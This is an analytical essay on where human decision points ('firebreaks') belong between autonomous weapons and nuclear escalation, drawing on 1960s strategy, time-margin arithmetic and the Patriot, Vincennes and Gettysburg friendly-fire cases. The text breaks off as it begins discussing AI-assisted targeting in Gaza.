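# Where to place a human firebreak between autonomous weapons and nuclear escalation

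## The argument for ordering military decisions by available time

A human firebreak is a point in a military chain of command where escalation to a higher level of violence stops unless a person decides to continue. American strategists borrowed the word "firebreak" from firefighting in the early 1960s to describe the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Some writers now apply it to people because armed forces are acquiring autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, and decision-support systems, which sort information or recommend actions to commanders. These systems can carry a conflict through several steps in the time a person needs to understand the first.

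A person cannot approve every step of a fight that moves in seconds, but most nuclear-armed governments have promised that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Where to draw the line between machine and human decisions is still an open question. One answer is to sort decisions by how much time they allow. Machines would make the fastest ones, but human judgement would be required wherever there is time for it, and in any case before nuclear use becomes a possibility.

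### The nuclear firebreak of the 1960s

According to Brodie (1965), in *Escalation and the Nuclear Option*, Alain Enthoven was the first person known to have used the word "firebreak" in this sense. Enthoven, a civilian official in Robert McNamara's Defense Department, gave several speeches on the idea, and one in Los Angeles on 10 February 1963 drew particular attention. Brodie, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, had written in 1959 of a "vast watershed of difference" between using nuclear weapons and not using them. The firebreak school further argued that this was the only practicable distinction on which to base limits in war, so the United States should defend it and persuade others of it.

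Six days before the Los Angeles speech, Enthoven explained his reasoning to a military group studying tactical, or battlefield, nuclear weapons. A *Memorandum for the Record* (1963), since published by the U.S. State Department, records his views. Where both sides had comparable numbers of these weapons, he saw no advantage in using them first in most situations, because any region where they exploded would lose its population and industry. He therefore thought conventional forces had to be strong enough to hold off a conventional attack alone. Tactical nuclear weapons still had two main purposes, to deter the other side from using its own and to continue the fight if deterrence failed.

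Enthoven also wanted the armed forces to be organized around the line between conventional and nuclear war. He disliked dual-capable units, which can deliver either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and proposed two separate forces. The nuclear force would "stay lost" but alert while the conventional one fought. He objected to the Davy Crockett, a short-range nuclear weapon for ground troops, partly because it would sit at the front, exposed and hard to control, and partly because its presence there signalled an intent to go nuclear from the outset. A side can keep to a firebreak only if it can hold its ground with conventional forces, so his argument depended on a contested estimate of Soviet conventional strength. Enthoven believed that American intelligence overstated that strength, and the memorandum's drafter noted that nobody had discussed what would happen to the concept if the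 existing estimates were right.

Brodie reported the standard argument for drawing the line at zero nuclear weapons rather than at some maximum size of bomb, which was that an enemy could mistake or deliberately exaggerate the size of the bombs used and reply with larger ones. A limit of zero requires no measurement. The economist Thomas Schelling gave a related reason in his 2005 Nobel lecture, which was that the line is a convention and holds because everyone expects it to. By the end of the 1950s, engineers could make nuclear weapons with less explosive power than the largest conventional ones. Some planners thought the taboo should not apply to these small weapons, but the established convention ignored size and covered them too. A size limit would have cut across the overlap between nuclear and conventional weapons.

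Herman Kahn, another nuclear strategist, agreed that the line was clear but thought there could be others. Watts (2013), in *Nuclear-Conventional Firebreaks and the Nuclear Taboo*, quotes his 1984 remark that the firebreaks between nuclear and conventional war are "very large and very clear". Kahn's wider point was that adversaries could in theory observe further firebreaks inside a nuclear war, such as sparing cities or each other's homelands. In 1966, a writer for the U.S. Naval Institute counted both Kahn and Schelling among those who would not rule out a limited, rationally conducted nuclear war. They could believe this and still think the first line much easier to hold than the later ones.

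Brodie accepted that the distinction mattered but doubted that it made good policy. He thought its enthusiasts relied on a mechanical barrier when they should have studied the wills and fears of the two opponents. The barrier would work only if the opponent also believed in it, and that belief might do harm. He thought Soviet leaders gave way so quickly in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 because they saw any fighting with the United States as extremely dangerous. If they had trusted in a firebreak, they might have let the crisis go further. He also questioned whether a barrier would hold better if the two sides first fought a large conventional war right up to it.

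### From weapons to people

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, applies the word "firebreak" to the chain of command. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) lists the "sidestepping of human firebreaks to escalation" among the dangers of bringing AI into nuclear affairs, along with miscalculation by machines and the speed of AI-enabled warfare, but he uses the phrase in passing and does not define it. Klare and Liang (2024) use the idea more specifically in the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*. They want nuclear powers to separate the systems that warn of an attack from the systems that authorise a nuclear response, so that a person has to carry the warning system's output into the authorisation system. That person would be the firebreak, and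 would block several kinds of accident, including some that start with an unreliable algorithm.

The original idea of a firebreak relied heavily on both sides being able to see whether a nuclear weapon had gone off. With a human firebreak, neither side can see whether a person approved the other's last move. Horowitz notes that outsiders cannot directly observe how much autonomy a system has. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) makes a similar point about threats of automatic retaliation, which are hard to demonstrate in advance because the automation is software. A human firebreak is therefore a poor candidate for the kind of tacit convention that Schelling described.

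A person who must approve the next step can stop their own side's machines whether or not the enemy believes in the arrangement, which weakens Brodie's objection about the opponent's cooperation. His worry about what happens below the barrier still applies, because a commander who trusts that someone higher up will halt an escalation in time has less reason to halt it early.

### Echelons and loops

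Armed forces divide command into echelons. A weapon crew or pilot at the tactical echelon fights a particular engagement. A theatre headquarters at the operational echelon combines many engagements into a campaign. The national leadership, at the strategic echelon, decides whether to fight and with what kinds of weapon.

The usual model of a single military decision is the observe-orient-decide-act cycle, or OODA loop, which US Air Force colonel John Boyd devised for fighter pilots. The pilot observes a change in the situation, orients by using training and experience to make sense of it, decides what to do, and acts, and then the cycle begins again. Boyd claimed that a pilot who completes the cycle faster than an opponent can dominate him. Advocates of military AI have borrowed the model because they expect software to shorten every part of the cycle.

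Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, doubts that Boyd's loop scales up from air combat to war. Boyd had in mind a duel between two similar aircraft, with few inputs. A war involves many people in loops that run at different paces and depend on one another, so a bad observation in one place can spoil decisions elsewhere, and haste makes the damage worse. Enemy leaders may also know different things and reason differently, so it is unclear what getting ahead of their loop would mean. Speed is also only part of a good decision, and Daniels would have commanders act when their advantage is greatest, which may not be as early as possible.

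A second set of terms describes the person's role. Someone is in the loop if the weapon cannot engage a target until that person has selected and authorised it, a definition that the Arms Control Association's factsheet *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* traces to the US Department of Defense in 2012. Someone on the loop supervises and can stop the action, but the machine does not wait for approval. In a fully automated system the person is out of the loop. Being on the loop is a fragile safeguard when time is short, because the machine may finish before the supervisor understands what it is doing and can stop it.

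### The premises

The argument for ordering decisions by time circulates in pieces, and different writers hold different pieces of it. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. Military decisions allow very different amounts of time. Horowitz and colleagues supply examples from both ends: finding and attacking a single missile submarine can take hours or even days, while in air combat an autonomous aircraft could win through reaction speed alone.
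2. Human judgement needs a minimum of time. Horowitz relies here on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who distinguished rapid, intuitive judgement (System 1) from slow deliberation (System 2). Speed makes leaders more likely to fall back on the rapid kind.
3. Where a decision allows less than that minimum, a machine must act. Robert Work, as US deputy secretary of defense, argued in this spirit that algorithms would outpace people and push combat to "machine speed".
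4. Higher echelons have more time, and more is at stake in what they decide. On stakes, Horowitz and colleagues expect states to accept autonomy more readily in conventional weapons than in nuclear ones. On time the support is thinner. Daniels describes loops of different pace but does not claim that they slow down as rank rises.
5. A human decision should therefore be mandatory at the lowest echelon that has enough time for one, and always before nuclear use comes into play. Klare and Liang's proposal for warning systems fits this conclusion. So does a suggestion by Horowitz that states which use AI to recognise missile launches could still agree to keep a person in the loop for any launch of their own.

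The premise that a machine must act holds only if the commander insists on an effect that will otherwise be lost. A crew with a missile coming at it has a strong reason to insist. A force that hopes to strike before its enemy does has a weaker one, since it could also wait or choose a slower plan. Klare and Liang reject the premise outright for autonomous weapons. They want binding rules that keep such weapons under human oversight at all times and require any that lose radio contact with their controllers to shut down. Under such rules a force would sometimes lose an engagement that a machine could have won, and whether that risk is acceptable is a large part of the dispute.

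The minimum time that human judgement needs also varies with the tools people use, and better tools can make judgement worse. In experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, which Horowitz cites, people who monitored a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people who had no aid. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to flag, and they followed its advice even when their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. An estimate of the minimum therefore has to include time for checking the machine, though people may not use that time to check.

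### The time margin

A simple sum makes the comparison between decisions explicit. Let the time available, $T$, be the time between the first sign of an event and the last moment at which a response still has its effect. The time margin $M$ is what remains after the human process has run:

$$M = T - (t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{communicate}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{carry out}})$$

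If $M$ is negative, a person cannot make the decision in time. In an invented example, a ship's crew has 40 seconds between the first radar trace of a missile and the last moment an interceptor can stop it. Detection takes 8 seconds, communication 4, understanding 15, the decision 6 and carrying it out 10. The total is 43 seconds, so the margin is minus 3. Software that cuts detection to 2 seconds raises the margin to plus 3. If the enemy then fields a faster missile and $T$ falls to 30 seconds, the margin drops to minus 7.

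This is a way to account for time, not a theory of judgement. Real crews detect, talk and interpret at once, so the terms overlap. A positive margin shows only that a person could have decided, not that the decision would have been good. $T$ depends on what the commander wants to achieve. A government whose nuclear weapons can survive an attack can still retaliate hours after the first explosion, so its deadline is later than that of a government that believes it must fire before the missiles land.

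Referring an event up the chain of command shrinks the margin. If the ship's crew has to ask fleet headquarters for permission, the missile does not slow down, so $T$ stays at 40 seconds, but headquarters needs additional time to receive the question, understand it and reply. Senior commanders have more time only when they are deciding about something that unfolds more slowly.

Horowitz and colleagues describe how automation can lengthen or shorten the time leaders have to decide. It adds time when software sorts sensor data that would overwhelm human analysts. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to help monitor drone video, was a first step towards this. Clearer, more current information could reassure leaders that no surprise attack is under way, and more resilient communications could keep them in touch with their forces. Horowitz adds that recognising a missile launch sooner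 could give a leader some extra minutes to deliberate.

Autonomous weapons leave leaders less time to decide by speeding up the fighting. Faster reactions win individual engagements, and enough fast engagements speed up a whole campaign. Some Chinese scholars have imagined an eventual "battlefield singularity", where events move too fast for humans to make the decisions. Leaders who fear losing that quickly, or losing before they notice, may prepare in ways that take people out of the nuclear decision or leave less time for it. They may automate more of the launch process, put nuclear forces on higher alert or authorize field commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. They may also plan to strike first, or to launch on warning, before incoming warheads arrive.

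Horowitz and colleagues observe that some automation may help when one side has it and do harm when both do. The arithmetic supports this, because the seconds one side saves in carrying out an attack are subtracted from the other side's $T$, so each side can improve its own procedures and still end up with a smaller margin than it had at the start. Shortening a side's own launch procedure gives its leaders longer to weigh ambiguous evidence, but it also removes steps at which somebody might have caught a mistake.

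### Flash war

In the extreme case of compression, called flash war, opposing machines react to each other and escalate a conflict faster than people can intervene. The analogy is with the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points. Most of the loss occurred and was reversed within minutes, as automated trading programs reacted to falling prices and to one another's orders. A mechanism at the Chicago exchange helped stop the spiral by pausing trading in one important futures contract for five seconds. The exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices.

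Engineers would call the underlying condition tight coupling, in which one action triggers the next with little slack. Horowitz and colleagues describe slack as time, visibility and the opportunity for a person to step in, and warn that automation can reduce it. They class a strike caused by an autonomous weapon's malfunction as accidental escalation. Escalation is inadvertent if the weapon does what its commander intended but crosses an enemy red line that the commander's side didn't know about. If the enemy's systems respond at machine speed, four or five exchanges may take place before the two governments learn of the first.

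The analogy illustrates the danger well but is a poor guide to the remedy. A stock exchange has an operator who can halt all trading at once and undo some of the damage afterwards. Two states at war have no such operator, and losses such as a sunk ship can't be undone. The five-second pause was also automatic, and it worked because it interrupted the machines, without anyone having to understand what was happening. The episode therefore supports building pauses into automated systems more than it supports putting a person at that point.

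Evidence from actual wars is lacking. Horowitz and colleagues know of no accidental war, though there are historical examples of unintended escalation. The closest test is a 2020 RAND wargame, summarised by Daniels, in which decisions at machine speed led to quicker escalation and the machines handled signals meant to calm the crisis worse than people might have. A single game shows that the mechanism is plausible, but not how often it would operate.

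### Whether time, rank and stakes rise together

The premise most open to doubt is that available time and stakes both increase with rank. If both grew steadily from the gun crew to the head of state, a single point in the chain of command would separate machine decisions from human ones. Machines would handle the urgent, comparatively small matters below that point, and people would have both the time and the reason to decide those above it. The conclusion that a human should decide wherever there is time would then never conflict with the conclusion that a human should decide before nuclear use.

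The premise about machines and the conclusion conflict when a decision is both grave and fast. If a choice about nuclear weapons allows less time than a person needs, the premise implies that a machine should make it, but the conclusion reserves it for a person. A decision's stakes can also rise sharply without any change in its rank. Horowitz and colleagues give the example of an autonomous weapon that hits part of an enemy's regional command system that is linked to its nuclear command. The decision to release the weapon was tactical, but the enemy may see the strike as the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. A slow decision can also go wrong if the people with hours or months to think do not understand what they are deciding.

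The following cases test this premise on real decisions, from those that allow only seconds to those settled years in advance. The first concerns air-defence crews, for whom the stakes should be lowest and the case for automation strongest.

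## Air defence with seconds to decide: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the waves, and the curve of the earth hides it from a ship until it is close. A ship's radar 15 metres above the water can first see a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 25 km away. From there, the missile reaches the ship in 83 seconds at 300 metres a second, just below the speed of sound, or in 28 seconds at 900 metres a second.

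The crew can't use all of that time, because a missile that breaks up close to the ship can still shower it with debris. Suppose the crew has to intercept the missile at least 4 km out. The time available, $T$, is then 70 seconds for the slower missile and 23 for the faster one. The crew in the earlier example, which needed 43 seconds in all, would have 27 seconds to spare against the slower missile but would be 20 seconds late against the faster one. Neither figure allows for a second shot if the first one missed. The case for automation is strongest here, since the missile will hit the ship if nobody acts, and people who must approve each shot will act too late.

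### Automatic and semi-automatic modes

Patriot is the US Army's ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. A battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where a few soldiers watch screens. It reports to a battalion headquarters. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on the system, describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer tracks and classifies objects and helps prepare the shot, but it will not fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

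The crew is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode. Hawley's main complaint about automatic mode is that it gives operators few points at which to influence what the computer does. Patriot inherited this design from Safeguard, an American anti-missile system of the 1970s built to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where there is little friendly traffic to hit by mistake. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among aircraft of every kind. The Army first told units not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because engagements with Iraqi Scud missiles were too fast and complex for operators to control step by step. According to Hawley, the Army came out of the war overconfident and kept relying on automatic mode.

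The Navy's Aegis system does a similar job on cruisers and destroyers. NAVSEA, the command that equips the Navy's ships, says it compresses the sequence from detection to engagement "into seconds", with operators selecting the weapon. Aegis can also automate more of the process, from tracking a target through to the firing sequence. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for the manuals of ships' combat systems in general, distinguishes manual, semi-automatic and automatic operation. It also provides for crews to enter "doctrine", rules that select and adjust the system's automatic reactions. A crew that does this has made part of its decision before any target appears, and can only supervise in the final seconds.

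### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles detected the aircraft, but its screen displayed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions, heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired and killed both men aboard. The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

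The computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because of its flight profile and its lack of response to identification signals. Programmers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world, and the criteria were so broad that a jet beginning its descent met them. The British board of inquiry thought they should have been based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

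IFF was the Patriot crew's main independent check, and it had failed on both the aircraft and the battery. The Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. The battery could send an encrypted challenge but had not loaded the codes for the simpler, unencrypted one that all coalition aircraft used, though a transponder without power might not have answered that one either. The crew also had no wider picture of the airspace, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery.

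The crew could also have waited. The British board found that if they had, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports a milder conclusion from US Central Command, which found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement and that nobody had been negligent. The two findings are compatible, since the board listed those same rules among the causes.

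### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that the computer could select a target but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. This improvised human firebreak relied on a switch meant for another purpose and lasted ten days.

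On 2 April, Patriot screens near Karbala showed what appeared to be a ballistic missile. Hawley says that no such missile existed and attributes the track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The officer directing the battalion's engagements ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. He either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which this amounted to an order to fire. The interceptor's onboard seeker, searching for the missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

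According to Central Command's summary, as reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), operators mistook the aircraft itself for a missile and the command centre ordered the launch of two interceptors. In Hawley's account, by contrast, nobody decided to shoot. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, supports Hawley on the launcher order. Riggs, a television reporter who had been embedded with the battalion, relied on unnamed sources for the shootdown. He also found that none of the battalion's data recorders were working, so an exact reconstruction may be impossible.

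The accounts agree that the crews thought they had confirmation. Two batteries and the command centre all reported the same missile, and each report made the others seem more credible. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software development contributes to military accidents, notes that Patriot radars could generate false missile tracks when they operated close together and followed the same aircraft. Agreement between neighbouring batteries was therefore weak evidence of a real missile, because the conditions that led them to agree could also produce a false track. The crews could not have worked this out in a few seconds, but they could have been warned beforehand. A battery in Jordan had seen false tracks before the invasion, but according to an internal Army briefing that Riggs cites, this information never reached the units in Kuwait that supported the Marines.

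According to Riggs's sources, the crew could have pressed a tab to see whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked. About 100 miles further south, a second battery's screen then showed the other F/A-18 in White's flight as a ballistic missile. That battery had orders to launch, but its officers were further back and had more time, so they examined the flight data and held fire. This is the episode's best evidence that time for a human decision can save lives, because the two crews belonged to the same battalion and faced the same kind of false indication on the same night, but the second had time to check it.

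The next day, the battery that had fired on White displayed fifteen ballistic missiles at once while it was out of contact with the command centre. Its commanders had authority to shoot but no longer trusted the system, so they did not fire. They were apparently right, but if one of the fifteen had been real, they would have had no defence against it.

### One real missile for every 4,000 flights

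The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the US Secretary of Defense, reported these losses alongside Patriot's successes. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, and the board counted eight of the interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable success. During the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile.

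With 41,000 friendly sorties and only nine missiles, even a very accurate classifier produces a lot of false alarms. If it mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. This error rate is hypothetical, but the real problem was probably harder, because up to 60 batteries could observe the same flights and the board put the number of possible encounters in the millions.

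The board identified three shortfalls. The encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence systems did not share enough information, so a battery could be operating largely on its own. Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic", and operators were trained to trust the software. That would have suited a heavy missile attack, but this war involved few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft. The board wanted operators to have more oversight and control.

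This recommendation may seem odd when a fast missile leaves operators 23 seconds. Hawley, who also wants better oversight, accepts that a large salvo of ballistic missiles would overwhelm operators who had to approve each shot. Whether to require that approval depends on how many enemy missiles and friendly aircraft a commander expects, and commanders can estimate both before the shooting starts.

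### The *Vincennes* had four minutes

On 3 July 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an Aegis cruiser in Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz, fired two missiles at the airliner Iran Air flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. According to *Machine Failing*, four minutes passed between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire. That is a long time in air defence. The official investigation found that Aegis had supplied accurate data showing the aircraft climbing. But the crew reported that it was descending towards them, and took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter.

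The mistake has several possible explanations. The display didn't show how fast altitude was changing, so operators had to work it out in their heads or on paper from readings taken at different times. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, had argued angrily for such an indicator in the 1970s and lost. Someone may also have mistaken the falling distance to the aircraft for falling altitude. According to another reconstruction, Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number, and by the time the crew asked about the old one, the computer had reassigned it to a US aircraft descending to land on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman.

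Congress and the Navy's investigators favoured a psychological explanation, scenario fulfilment, in which people who expect an attack unconsciously discard evidence that does not fit. Later analysts put more weight on information overload and awkward displays. More time would help an overloaded crew, particularly if its displays were also better, but it might do little for a crew already convinced it was under attack. It could even give that crew longer to find evidence for its belief.

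The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed a false classification, while the *Vincennes* crew misread correct data. Telling operators to trust the computer less might have saved the Tornado, but it would have been poor advice on the *Vincennes*. The *Vincennes* case also shows that much can be at stake in a tactical decision. In a local encounter, the ship's captain killed 290 civilians by shooting down an airliner from a country with which the United States was not formally at war.

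Better technology and decades of experience have not removed the problem. In December 2024 the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two US F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea, mistaking them for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthi movement in Yemen. One missile destroyed the first jet after its crew ejected, and the other passed just behind the second jet. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* recounts that the ship's IFF and data link had been failing, and that the watch team did not know the IFF was down. The Navy's investigators still judged the captain's decision wrong given all the information available to him. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also cites as causes a lack of joint training and of "forceful backup", meaning colleagues who speak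 up when they think their commander is mistaken.

People who might have stopped the *Gettysburg* also reacted slowly. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. Both launches came within about a minute, so even a prompt order might have helped only the second aircraft.

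### A five-second minimum

In *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* (2026), Jacqueline Viteznik of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US policy group, proposed guaranteeing operators at least five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the attack it authorises. The concern is that an operator may have time to read a confidence score of 94 per cent but not to ask about the remaining 6 per cent. Existing Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not specify a length of time.

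The lower end of the estimate comes from studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. Drivers with less than about three seconds could not form even a minimal understanding of the situation. More time improved their understanding, but the gains diminished after about seven seconds. Five seconds is midway between the two. The upper end comes from research on combat identification, where delays of about ten seconds in updating positions made identification markedly worse. ARI treats ten seconds as the limit beyond which waiting does real harm, and five seconds leaves a margin below it.

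The default minimum would be five seconds for non-urgent attacks on people and on "platforms" such as ships and aircraft. Services could require longer, and operational commanders could waive the minimum. It would not apply to systems that intercept incoming munitions, such as guns that shoot down mortar rounds or Trophy, which protects armoured vehicles from rockets within milliseconds. ARI argues that physics sets the time limit in those cases.

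ARI acknowledges that it uses the driving studies as an analogy because there is little research on weapon operators. The analogy's most important weakness is that a driver who looks up sees the road directly and has years of practice at interpreting it, while a Patriot operator sees a symbol the computer has already chosen and has to judge whether it is wrong. Five more seconds help only if the operator can check the symbol against something else, such as a speed reading or a working IFF. The ten-second figure doesn't show how long a pause can safely last, because it concerns positions that arrive ten seconds late. An operator who pauses for ten seconds while the picture keeps refreshing ends up with more information.

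ARI also cites the Tornado shootdown, saying the operator had less than ten seconds from detection to impact. That is hard to reconcile with the Ministry of Defence's figure of about a minute to decide, which comes from an inquiry with access to witnesses and wreckage. On either figure, the crew could have had more than five seconds and still fired. ARI concedes that the case does not prove a five-second pause would have prevented the shootdown.

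A more basic difficulty is that a system can apply the exemption only by using its own classification of the target, because nobody yet knows what the target really is. A misclassification can therefore exempt a target from the safeguard meant to catch the error. The Patriot crew's screen showed the Tornado as an incoming missile, so the exemption would have covered it. It would also have covered White's F/A-18, which was displayed as a ballistic missile, and the jets that the *Gettysburg*'s crew took for cruise missiles. The *Vincennes* crew thought they were facing a fighter, so the minimum would have applied, but they already had 48 times as long. The rule as proposed would not clearly have changed the outcome in any of these four cases.

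One fix would be to exempt particular weapons rather than kinds of target. Trophy is designed only to stop munitions at very short range, so it could keep its exemption. Patriot and Aegis, which can shoot at both missiles and aircraft, would lose theirs unless a commander granted a waiver. Without a waiver, they would lose five seconds against a real missile, enough time for one flying at 900 metres a second to cover 4.5 km. Commanders expecting such missiles would presumably ask for the waiver, and the decision would then rest with whoever granted it.

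The strongest evidence for a delay comes from the British inquiry. If the battery had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have corrected itself, with little need for human thought. The pause that helped stop the 2010 stock market crash worked in much the same way. An air-defence system could be programmed to wait for a track to develop whenever the threat is far enough away, whether or not a person uses the time. The inquiry does not specify how long the battery would have had to wait.

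### Moving the judgement upstream

If people can't reliably correct a machine in the last few seconds, they could put their judgement into earlier decisions. Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that last-moment human overrides are least reliable in the high-stakes situations where people most want them. Any rule for choosing targets has to balance the risk of missing threats against the risk of attacking innocent people. Santoro thinks people should set that balance in doctrine, rules of engagement and system design, which can be debated and made consistent, because a stressed operator will set it differently each time.

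Santoro anticipates the reply that humans can read context. If the cues are regular enough to guide a person, he says, engineers can build them into a model, and if a situation is too novel for the model, a single operator under pressure is unlikely to do better. The *Vincennes* case supports him, since the crew's judgement was less accurate than the data on their own screens. The battery that spared the second F/A-18 is a counterexample, because its officers had time to consult a reading that the automatic process had apparently failed to use properly. An override can still be useful if it brings in information that the machine has not taken into account.

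*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the Red Cross, distinguishes controls on the weapon's settings, on the environment where it operates, and on the interaction between operator and machine. For Patriot in 2003, the settings included the criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, which were too broad. Controls on the environment would have included safe return corridors for aircraft, which the Defense Science Board recommended afterwards. The choice between automatic and semi-automatic mode shaped what the operators could do. Officials and commanders had hours, days or years to make all these decisions, rather than seconds. In air defence, then, a human firebreak is more likely to work when a commander switches on automatic mode than at the moment of firing. The commander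 needs to know what the mode will do, which the officer who readied the launchers apparently did not.

Santoro would keep operators to watch for signs that the whole system is failing. Hawley's experience makes this hard to rely on. He thinks people are very poor at supervising near-autonomous systems because they must stay alert through long periods when nothing happens. After the 2003 losses, an Army general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley adds that an automated system run by a poorly trained crew is fully autonomous in practice, regardless of the rules on human control.

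Having more time to decide, long before an engagement, does not guarantee better judgement either. Hawley had warned about the dangers of automating air defence in a 1992 working paper, and a technical specialist on the Army's inquiry later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. The Army had eleven years to act on the warning, and in that time it reduced both crew training and crew experience.

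Commanders can also overcorrect. After a Patriot battery shot down an F/A-18, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, forbade batteries to fire, even in self-defence, without its specific authorisation from a higher echelon. An incoming ballistic missile often left too little time to ask, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. Hawley notes that, luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down.

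## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran: when commanders choose to go fast

Air-defence crews are short of time because a missile is coming towards them. A force that bombs buildings from a list usually has more time, since most buildings will still be there the next day. Yet some reviewers in Israel's Gaza campaign reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target, and US commanders in the 2026 war against Iran reportedly bypassed warnings to save time. Both forces used decision-support systems, which formally leave the decision to a person. If commanders set these deadlines themselves, the lack of time for human judgement is a policy they could change.

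### From sensor data to an approved strike

A target normally passes through several stages before anyone attacks it. Drones, satellites and radio receivers collect data, and analysts search it for possible targets, which they compare with other intelligence. They nominate a target by recording what and where it is and why it is worth attacking. Other analysts vet the intelligence, legal advisers review the proposed strike, and a commander approves or rejects it. Planners then choose a weapon, the force attacks, and analysts assess the damage. In the US armed forces, a three-star officer usually gives the approval, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), though the decision on a sensitive target can go to someone more senior.

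Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that began in 2017 with drone video, is now used in most of these stages. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the platform that the software company Palantir runs for the project. Computer-vision models draw a yellow box around each possible target in live video. The platform puts these detections on one map with other intelligence, which for the US command in the Middle East came from 179 sources in 2024. A user can select a target, see a ranked list of aircraft or weapons that could attack it, compare their distance, fuel and time to strike, and send the order. Large language models let analysts query the data in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

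The Washington Post reported that Maven also suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance during the planning for Iran. People still have to validate the computer's labels, vet the intelligence, conduct a legal review and approve the strike. The legal review may be changing, although the evidence is second-hand. An opinion piece in Rudaw, an Iraqi Kurdish outlet, cites a magazine report that Maven can apply automated legal reasoning to the grounds for a strike.

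In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq invasion with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. CSIS cites this as the most striking public measure of the system's productivity. The comparison measures output and does not show how carefully either group checked its targets.

### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

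Most of what is publicly known about review times in Gaza comes from anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to +972 Magazine and Local Call, two linked Israeli outlets, for investigations published in 2023 and 2024. The articles describe three systems the army used after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. Gospel recommended buildings to bomb, Lavender marked individuals as suspected militants, and Where's Daddy alerted officers when a marked man had gone home.

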